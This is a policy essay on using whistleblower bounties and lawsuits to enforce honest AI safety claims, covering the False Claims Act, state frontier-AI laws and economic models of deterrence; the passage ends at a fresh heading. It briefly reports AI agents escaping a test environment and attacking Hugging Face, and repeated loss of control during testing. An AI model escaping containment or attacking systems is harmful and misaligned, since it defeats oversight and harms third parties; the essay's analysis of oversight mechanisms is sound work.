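# Whistleblower Bounties and Private Lawsuits as a Way to Enforce Honest AI Safety Claims

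## How whistleblower bounties work and what AI developers say about safety

A whistleblower bounty is a reward, set by law, for a private person who exposes someone else's wrongdoing. The main American form is the qui tam suit, a lawsuit that a private person brings on the government's behalf in return for a share of the money recovered. *Qui Tam* (2013), a Congressional Research Service report, translates the full Latin phrase roughly as "he who prosecutes for himself as well as for the King". Lawyers call the person bringing the suit the relator and the payment the relator's share. Unlike most plaintiffs, a relator need not have been a victim of the misconduct. Nearly all federal qui tam suits rest on the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false claims for government money with triple damages plus a penalty for each claim.

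Most of the money recovered under the Act comes from health care. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments, of which over $5.7 billion involved that industry. AI developers would be a new kind of defendant. They publish safety claims about their models that few people outside the companies can check.

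Before a release, a developer typically tests the model for dangerous abilities and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Readers of the card see the final number, but the staff who ran the test also know how many attempts came before it and which questions the team dropped. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that developers deliberately disclosed most of the shared information about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a law required it.

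Outside reviewers can better assess a developer's safety claims when the developer shows them non-public material. Anthropic gave METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR also saw non-public material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its finding of very low catastrophic risk. This does not show that the finding is wrong, only that the argument for it was inadequate. A reader with only the public text would have had less information for judging that argument.

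Such access depends on the developer's consent, and its terms can be disputed. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary co-written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, one of whom had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, which they deny. The commentary comes from people who help AI whistleblowers, so it is not neutral. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the company decides what an evaluator may learn.

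### What developers say about safety

A safety representation is a developer's statement about its evaluation results, its safeguards, the level of risk, or its compliance with its own frontier AI framework. That framework is a document describing how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Some safety representations are much easier to prove false than others. All the examples in this table are invented.

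| Kind of statement | Invented example | What staff might know |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | "The model refused 98 percent of 1,000 requests for help with weapons." | The team ran the test five times and published the best run. |
| Description of a safeguard | "A filter checks every answer about dangerous pathogens." | Engineers switched the filter off for some large customers. |
| Overall risk judgement | "The risk of catastrophic misuse is very low." | The internal estimate was higher. |
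| Compliance with the developer's own framework | "We finished every test our framework requires before release." | Two of the tests finished a week after release. |
| Promise about future conduct | "We will halt deployment if the model passes this danger threshold." | Managers had already decided to carry on regardless. |

The score and the statement of compliance are the easiest to check, because the company has a log or a dated file to compare them with. Descriptions of safeguards can also be checked if they make clear which systems they cover. A sentence about "our safeguards" might be true of the public product but false of the same model used inside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have many times failed to deploy internal safeguards.

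Risk judgements are harder to disprove than factual claims. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models will contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. No log file could disprove that judgement, so an insider would have to show that the people who wrote it did not believe it or left out contrary evidence. Developers also have no agreed standard for reporting misalignment, as *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) points out, so two companies can use the same words for different findings.

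AI companies often make safety promises, but these are weakly enforced. The commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023 are not legally binding, and no independent body enforces them. *Fixed or just hidden?* cites researchers who used public information to score 16 of the signatories and found that the average company earned about half of the maximum score. A low score may reflect a company's silence as much as a broken promise, and again only its staff would know which.

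### A suit from filing to payment

Companies have already settled False Claims Act allegations that they faked test results. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two asphalt companies that agreed in February 2026 to pay $30 million over federally funded roads in Ohio, though no court found them liable. The Justice Department alleged that for more than a decade they skipped required tests of their asphalt mixes, submitted results with data copied from earlier submissions, and reported false quality-control results.

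Now suppose a federal agency buys access to an AI model under a contract that requires the model to refuse at least 95 percent of the dangerous requests in a specified test. The developer sends forty invoices and certifies on each one that the model meets the requirement. An engineer on the evaluation team knows that the model refused only 80 percent and that a manager changed the result. Lawyers call this false certification, a claim for payment that states or implies compliance with a requirement the claimant has not met.

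To win, the engineer must prove that someone made a claim for government money that was false or rested on a false record. The engineer must also prove that the developer acted "knowingly", a state of mind called scienter. The U.S. Code (2020) defines "knowingly" as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth, or reckless disregard of it. The engineer doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. The falsehood must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision to pay.

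The engineer starts by filing a complaint in federal court, in the government's name and under seal, so that neither the developer nor the public learns of it. The engineer also sends the government a copy and a written account of substantially all the important evidence the engineer has. Under the U.S. Code, the seal lasts at least 60 days, and a court can extend it for good cause. Once the engineer has filed, no other private person can bring a related suit on the same facts. Whistleblowers therefore have a reason to file quickly, since a colleague who files second gets nothing from their own suit.

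While the seal lasts, the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case, which is known as intervention. If it intervenes, it has primary responsibility for the case and the engineer stays on as a party. If it declines, the engineer may continue alone, though a court can still let the government intervene later for good cause. The government can have the suit dismissed over the engineer's objection, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It can also settle on terms the engineer dislikes if the court finds them fair. The engineer cannot drop the suit without written consent from both the court and the Attorney General.

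Most of the deterrent comes from the amount the developer would owe. Suppose the case goes to trial and the court finds that the government lost $4 million because the model did not meet the requirement. The Act triples that to $12 million and adds a penalty for each false claim. Phillips & Cohen's *False Claims Act Penalties Annual Increase for Inflation* lists the 2025 penalties as $14,308 to $28,619 per violation. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told federal agencies to keep those amounts for another year because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of price data needed to adjust them. For forty invoices, the penalties total $572,320 to $1,144,760, so the developer owes roughly $12.6 million to $13.1 million.

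The relator receives 15 to 25 percent of that sum if the government took over the case, depending on how much the relator contributed, and 25 to 30 percent if the relator pursued it alone. In this example, the engineer would receive between $1.9 million and $3.3 million if the government took over, and between $3.1 million and $3.9 million otherwise. The defendant also pays the engineer's reasonable legal fees. The court may award double damages instead of triple if the developer gives investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, before any proceedings begin, and then cooperates fully.

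Several rules guard against abuse of the reward system. A court can cut the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for their part in it gets nothing. A relator who sues without the government and loses may have to pay the defendant's legal costs if the court finds the suit clearly frivolous or meant to harass. Under the public disclosure bar, a court must dismiss a suit that repeats allegations already disclosed in certain federal proceedings and reports or in the news media, unless the relator is an original source of the information or the government opposes dismissal. The bar is meant to stop parasitic suits, which are built on information that was already public or known to the government. It also hinders data miners, relators with no inside knowledge who find suspected fraud by analysing public data.

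An engineer who sues will probably worry about their job before the reward. The Act gives employees, contractors and agents a separate claim if an employer fires, demotes, threatens or harasses them for trying to stop a violation. The remedies include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for special damages such as legal costs. The employee has three years from the retaliation to bring that claim.

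Congress passed the original Act in 1863, during the Civil War, and promised the informer half of the recovery; its Senate sponsor called the idea "setting a rogue to catch a rogue", according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1943, after the Attorney General complained of parasitic suits, Congress halved the maximum share and barred suits based on information the government already held. The 1986 amendments introduced triple damages, raised the maximum share to 30 percent and added the protection from retaliation. A U.S. Senate (1986) committee report defended the amendments by citing rising fraud in government programmes. Relators filed 1,297 suits in the 2025 fiscal year.

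### Rewards without a lawsuit, and protection without a reward

A legislature can encourage insiders to speak up without letting them sue, by setting up a reward programme run by an agency. The agency pays for tips but alone decides whether to bring a case. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which police American financial markets, both run one. Each pays 10 to 30 percent of the sanction that results from a tip. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes something similar for AI, with a central office that would receive and investigate tips from across the industry. The paper credits the securities programme with recovering more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

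The percentages are similar, but the schemes differ in who can start a case. If the Justice Department declines a qui tam suit without having it dismissed, the relator can still pursue it in court. An informant whose tip the agency ignores cannot take the case to court and collects nothing. This protects companies from weak private suits, but it also means that a good tip may go nowhere if the agency is understaffed or unwilling to act. Beri and Baker list adequate staff and funding among the conditions for success. Their programme would uncover breaches of AI regulation, so it also needs regulations that apply to developers.

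A more modest approach is to protect whistleblowers but pay them only compensation for retaliation. Most current American proposals on AI take this form. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the coverage of dangers the bill's most important feature, since existing law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. Gordon Schnell of Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, welcomed the bill but noted that it lacks the rewards he considers central to the success of the government's other whistleblower programmes.

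Whether protection alone is enough depends partly on what an insider stands to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage. The bill's remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, but the text doesn't make clear whether they cover lost equity. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, is narrower in another way. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only where the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A report of an inflated benchmark score would seldom meet that threshold.

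Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill leaves out researchers at independent evaluation organisations, who may be well placed to notice that a developer has reported its results selectively. These researchers work for the evaluator, often under a partnership in which the developer pays nothing. The False Claims Act is broader because it lets any "person" sue, regardless of employer. An outside evaluator with evidence of a faked result could sue as a relator if the fake result had helped to obtain federal money.

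### The limit: government money

In the False Claims Act, a "claim" is a request or demand for money or property, not an assertion, as it is in everyday speech. The request must be made to the federal government, or to a contractor or grantee that is spending federal money on the government's behalf or to advance a government programme. A false safety statement on a company's website is not such a request, so it does not by itself give a relator grounds to sue, however many people it misleads.

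In the engineer's case, the false 95 percent figure on the invoices exposes the developer to triple damages. If the developer publishes the same figure in a public system card and no federal payment depends on it, the Act does not apply, even though the figure is just as false and the same manager changed it. The Act could cover a system card if the developer used it to win or keep a federal contract, because the Act also penalizes false records or statements that are material to a false claim.

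The federal AI market is growing, which creates more opportunities for False Claims Act suits. Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, put the potential value of federal AI contracts at about $356 million in the 2022 fiscal year and $4.6 billion a year later. They expect most suits against AI contractors to concern false statements about what a model can do. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) adds that a developer with no government contract may still be liable if it sells to a contractor, knows that government requirements apply, and so causes the contractor to submit a false claim. These are forecasts by lawyers who work on such cases. No qui tam suit over a frontier developer's safety representations is publicly known as of December 2026, although a recent one could still be under seal. Evidence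 on whether bounties would work for AI safety claims therefore has to come from other industries, where the false statements concerned medical bills, road surfaces or network security.

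## Which laws already punish false AI safety statements, and who can enforce them

A developer that publishes a false safety figure may break other laws even when no federal payment depends on that figure. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute against false statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models. The European Union can fine developers that mislead its regulators, and older consumer protection laws forbid deceptive claims about almost any product. Only public officials can collect penalties under these laws, which offer no reward to informants.

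### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, also may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented or complied with their own frontier AI framework.

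A developer that falsely says "We finished every test our framework requires before release" would break the ban on misleading statements about compliance. Misreporting how often a model refuses weapons requests would probably count as a false statement about catastrophic risk if the test covered biological or chemical weapons. An inflated score on an ordinary coding test would normally break neither ban.

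A large developer cannot avoid these rules by staying silent, because it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. It may do this in the system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator who doubts a published summary should be able to check it against that information.

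SB 53 exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere but unreasonable statement can therefore still break the law. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than the False Claims Act, which requires at least reckless disregard of the truth.

The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and only large developers are liable, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the ban but owes no civil penalty under the Act. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while considering the bill.

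That cap is low, at no more than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. In the engineer's hypothetical case, one false refusal rate cost the developer at least $12.6 million under the False Claims Act. If the developer had published the same rate only in a system card, California could have collected at most $1 million, unless the attorney general proved more than one violation. The statute has no rule for counting violations when a company repeats a claim.

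SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but offers no bounties. Its main protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report either a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, a high threshold that Sayidali and colleagues criticise, or a violation of the Act itself. An evaluator who exposes a developer's false statement about compliance with its framework therefore doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger. An employee who sues over retaliation and wins may recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

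According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind the law is that companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. That check still depends on officials finding out which claims to doubt.

### Similar laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large frontier developers for false statements, but private individuals will not, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The earlier maximums were $10 million and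 $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's legislators also dropped the original bill's whistleblower protections and its requirement that developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both provisions could have helped to expose false statements.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 7 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a ban much like California's on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, with a good-faith exception. The penalties match New York's. Only the attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins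 Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois also kept the audit requirement, so from 2028 large developers must have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. An auditor with access to test logs might catch a false compliance statement even if no employee came forward.

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models that respond to its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if they were only negligent. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since August 2026.

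The European rule is a much stronger deterrent than the American state laws, but it covers only what a developer tells the regulator. It does not cover a misleading system card unless the developer also submits the card in response to a request. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but it does not provide for a reward.

### What enforcers have done without bounties

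The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying risks before release. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards for models at that level to prevent behaviour such as deception or the sabotage of safety research, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

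OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. A court might first have to decide whether such contested wording can support a claim.

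The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year. OpenAI had promised in a new framework, published in May, to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had since published no tiers for its major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. No SB 53 case over either accusation is publicly known as of December 2026.

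Anyone can check whether the tiers are missing by reading the system cards. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is harder to settle from outside because it depends partly on what OpenAI's experts believed about the model's autonomy and what evidence they had. An OpenAI employee could help settle it, but would receive no payment under SB 53.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, over a different event and mainly under older laws. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It calls those statements misleading and accuses OpenAI of failing to follow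 its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's caption cites public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. At that rate, the state would have to prove 400 violations to collect $1 million from one defendant, while SB 53 allows $1 million for a single serious violation. But the older Unfair Competition Law covers a misleading statement about any safeguard, whether or not the risk is catastrophic, and the state does not have to prove intent to deceive.

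The suit also suggests how much an enforcer can learn without paying insiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although Xinhua put the number it had disclosed publicly at 27. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, but says the company responded mostly with public material and redacted messages. The state says it still does not have a full account of the incidents. OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards. In August it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

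In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patient records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the Texas attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed that any advertising with such figures would explain how it defines and calculates them.

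The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, took a similar approach in its 2025 case against Workado. The company claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate, but the agency cited independent testing that found the tool was only 53 percent accurate on general text. The order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers. It imposed no fine, but violating it could lead to one.

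These two cases show that public enforcers can act on a false performance figure without a bounty. They also show a problem for reward schemes, since an informant promised a percentage of a settlement gets nothing if the settlement involves no money. To reward informants in such cases, a legislature would have to add financial penalties or pay the rewards from another source.

Florida brought a much broader case in June 2026, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its deceptive practices law and the common law. The complaint disputes OpenAI's assurances about safety, including advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. As evidence of unreliability, it cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45 percent of answers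 on world events. That is weak evidence of whether the protections for teenagers worked. The complaint also refers to two shootings whose suspects had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police, Action News Jax reported.

Private groups can sometimes sue under consumer law too, though the remedies are more limited. In November 2026 four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order rather than money. Its opening pages rely heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and argue that the companies cannot control what they are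 building, so the groups' main objection is to the danger rather than to exaggerated safety claims.

Private plaintiffs might also try to enforce SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their frontier AI statutes. SB 53 has no comparable express bar, but it reserves its civil penalty for California's attorney general. Even if a court allowed such a suit, a private plaintiff could not collect any of that penalty.

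### Federal contracts and the White House Accord

False Claims Act bounties depend on federal money, so the terms of federal AI contracts matter a great deal. The government-wide terms contain little about catastrophic risk. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to require that the large language models they buy be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. A vendor that loses its contract for breaking these terms must pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

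The Office of Management and Budget followed in December 2025 with guidance telling agencies to request documents such as model or system cards from vendors. A knowingly faked system card submitted in response could support a qui tam suit if it was material to the agency's decision. The relator's claim would be easier to make if the contract set a specific safety requirement, such as the 95 percent refusal rate in the engineer's case, and individual agencies can negotiate such terms. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

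Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord of September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is not a contract of this kind, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

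A company that misses these dates breaks a promise but owes no penalty under the Accord. The lack of a penalty fits the administration's stated preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House has considered giving the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

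The Accord could still lead companies to make statements that other laws cover. Suppose a developer announces that its auditor approved its controls against catastrophic misuse, when the auditor had refused to. California's attorney general could treat the announcement as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, and the Federal Trade Commission could treat it as deceptive. A relator could sue if a federal contract made a successful audit a condition of payment. The auditor's staff would be well placed to notice the lie.

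### Bills before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which offers whistleblowers no reward, went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a guide to the bill, showed no further action as of June 2026. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Because Congress treats the defence bill as essential, Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

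The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a separate discussion draft published by Rep. Obernolte's office, combines protection from retaliation with transparency rules and independent audits. Congress had not passed the bill, the amendment or the draft by early December 2026.

The whistleblower bill, if passed, may not protect people who report the false statements that SB 53 forbids, because the specific bans on such statements are in state rather than federal law. Gitau and colleagues list employees who report violations of state AI law among the witnesses the bill could leave unprotected. A federal transparency law might close this gap by creating a federal ban, but it might also displace the state bans, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

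### Where a bounty applies

Whether an existing bounty applies depends on who received the false statement and whether it led to a payment. California and New York have their own false claims acts, which let private people bring qui tam suits over false claims for state money, so a developer that used faked results to sell a model to a state agency could be sued there. The Securities and Exchange Commission rewards tips about false statements to investors. Those rewards will become more relevant as developers sell shares to the public, and Anthropic filed an amended registration statement to do so in November 2026.

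| Law or commitment | False statement covered | Maximum penalty | Who can enforce it | Reward for an informant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Material to a claim for federal money | Triple damages plus up to $28,619 per claim | Justice Department or a relator | 15 to 30 percent of the recovery |
| California and New York false claims acts | Material to a claim for state money | Triple damages plus penalties | Public officials or a relator | A share of the recovery |
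| Federal securities law | Material to investors | Varies | Securities and Exchange Commission; investors can sue for their losses | 10 to 30 percent of large sanctions |
| California's SB 53 | About catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | False statements by large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | None |
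| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, from 2027 | About catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | None |
| EU AI Act | Given to the European Commission in reply to a request | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Likely to deceive the public | $2,500 per violation | Public officials; some private plaintiffs, but not for penalties | None |
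| Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceptive to consumers | Usually an order first, with fines for breaking it | Federal Trade Commission | None |
| White House Accord | None | None | Nobody | None |

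## What economic theory predicts about bounties

Economists treat a false statement as a gamble. The developer gains if buyers and officials believe an exaggerated figure, and loses if someone proves it false. An insider who knows the real figure also gambles by reporting it, which may bring a reward, a ruined career or both. A bounty deters exaggeration only if it persuades enough insiders to come forward that a developer can expect to lose more than it gains by lying.

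### Two inequalities

A developer that cares only about money overstates when:

*G* > *p* × *S*

*G* is the developer's gain from the overstatement, such as extra sales or an earlier release. *p* is the chance that an enforcer detects and punishes the overstatement, and *S* is the sanction. Customers who leave after exposure would add to *S*, but their number is hard to predict, so the calculations below count only legal sanctions.

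An insider reports when:

*q* × *b* × *R* + *M* > *C*

*q* is the chance that the report succeeds, *b* is the informant's share and *R* is the amount recovered, which equals *S* if the developer pays in full. *M* is the moral satisfaction of reporting, expressed in dollars. *C* is the expected cost to the insider in career, equity and legal risk.

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2023) models False Claims Act suits in a similar way, with a chance of winning, an expected recovery and a private cost. Relators cannot represent themselves, so in that model the relator and a lawyer must both agree to file. A lawyer paid only for winning will make much the same calculation but leave out moral satisfaction. A relator with a sound case worth little money may therefore never find a lawyer.

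The two decisions are connected because insiders' reports raise *p*. In *Noise Reduction*, Casey and Niblett imagine 1,000 suppliers with government contracts worth $20 million each. A hundred of them could each gain $6 million by lying about their materials, and the sanction is $20 million. The agency can afford only 50 investigations. If it picks firms at random, *p* is 5 percent and the expected penalty is $1 million, so all hundred lie. If it knew which hundred could gain by lying, *p* would be 50 percent and the expected penalty would be $10 million, more than the gain from lying.

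Tips help only if the agency can tell which are accurate. Suppose it receives 100 accurate tips and 400 inaccurate ones and cannot tell them apart. Its 50 investigations will catch about ten of the 100 liars, which makes *p* 10 percent and the expected penalty $2 million. Casey and Niblett give *p* as 20 percent and the expected penalty as $4 million, but 20 percent is the share of investigations that find fraud, not the chance that a lying firm is caught. Either expected penalty is too small to stop the firms from lying.

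### A bounty under SB 53

Suppose California paid informants 10 to 30 percent of the SB 53 penalty. At the maximum of $1 million per violation, an insider who was certain to succeed would receive $100,000 to $300,000. Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared AI whistleblower laws, puts the OpenAI equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at about $1.7 million. If an insider was sure to lose that much, even the largest reward would cover less than a fifth of the loss, so *M* would have to be worth more than $1.4 million to make up the rest.

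Few insiders would be certain to lose everything. An insider who sees a 10 percent chance of losing $1.7 million has an expected loss of $170,000, which a guaranteed $300,000 reward would more than cover. But if the report has only a 50 percent chance of success, the expected reward is $150,000, which is less than the expected loss even before counting any damage to the insider's career. Most people would also want more than their expected loss before risking most of their savings. Equity in a private AI company is hard to sell, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees often depend on sales the company itself arranges. This gives the company leverage over employees long after their shares vest.

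This result is due to the low cap on penalties. An insider who is certain to succeed and receives 30 percent of the recovery needs it to exceed about $5.7 million to outweigh a loss of $1.7 million. That would take six violations at the maximum penalty, or 18 if the insider's share were 10 percent. If the chance of success is only 50 percent, the numbers rise to 12 and 35. Under the $10 million maximum that California's legislators abandoned, one violation would have been enough for an insider with a 30 percent share and at least a 57 percent chance of success.

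The cap matters even more for the developer. If insiders reported every overstatement and the state won every case, the expected penalty would still be at most $1 million per violation. A larger bounty cannot raise that maximum, because it increases *p* but not *S*.

*Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati 2017) argues that minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones. The law tends to set lower sanctions for minor violations, so deterring them requires a higher chance that someone will report them. A larger reward can deter a violation only if the sanction exceeds the gain. If the penalty is $1 million per violation, no reward can deter an overstatement worth more than that to the developer unless the state can prove several violations.

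### A bounty on a federal contract

Suppose a developer wins a $20 million federal contract with a faked refusal rate, and a court treats the whole price as the government's loss. Triple damages would be $60 million, before any penalties for individual claims. The relator would receive $9 million to $15 million if the government intervened, or $15 million to $18 million if the relator won without the government.

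Casey and Niblett cite figures from 2009 in which 95 percent of the suits the government joined ended in a settlement or judgment in its favour, compared with 6 percent of those it declined to join. The government presumably joins the stronger cases, so its help probably explains only part of the gap.

| Case | Recovery | Informant's share | Chance of success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
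| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 30 percent (hypothetical) | 100 percent (assumed) | $0.3 million |
| SB 53, six violations | $6 million | 30 percent (hypothetical) | 100 percent (assumed) | $1.8 million |
| Federal contract, government intervenes | $60 million | 15 to 25 percent | 95 percent | $8.6 million to $14.3 million |
| Federal contract, government declines | $60 million | 25 to 30 percent | 6 percent | $0.9 million to $1.1 million |
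| Federal contract, before the government decides | $60 million | 15 to 30 percent | 26 percent | $2.6 million to $4.0 million |

An engineer has to file before knowing whether the government will intervene. In the 2009 figures, the government intervened in about 22 percent of cases, and 26 percent of all suits succeeded. At those odds the expected reward is above $1.7 million, so the engineer would gain on average even if filing were certain to mean losing the equity. An engineer with a dated test log probably has better odds than the average relator.

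Bounties can also make lying unprofitable for the developer. Suppose the lie is worth $6 million, as in Casey and Niblett's example, and the penalty is $60 million. If random checks catch 5 percent of liars, the expected penalty is $3 million, so lying is profitable. If an insider is sure to sue and has a 26 percent chance of success, the expected penalty is $15.6 million, which is more than the lie is worth.

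This result depends on the size of the recovery, and $60 million is optimistic. If the case settled for $20 million, the expected reward would be only $0.9 million to $1.3 million. The engineer with the forty invoices, whose case was worth about $13 million, could expect $0.6 million to $0.9 million at average odds. Neither sum would make up for a certain loss of $1.7 million. Bounties therefore work best for large contracts and for insiders with little equity, but the people who know most about a frontier model's tests may have a lot of equity.

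### Waiting for a larger reward

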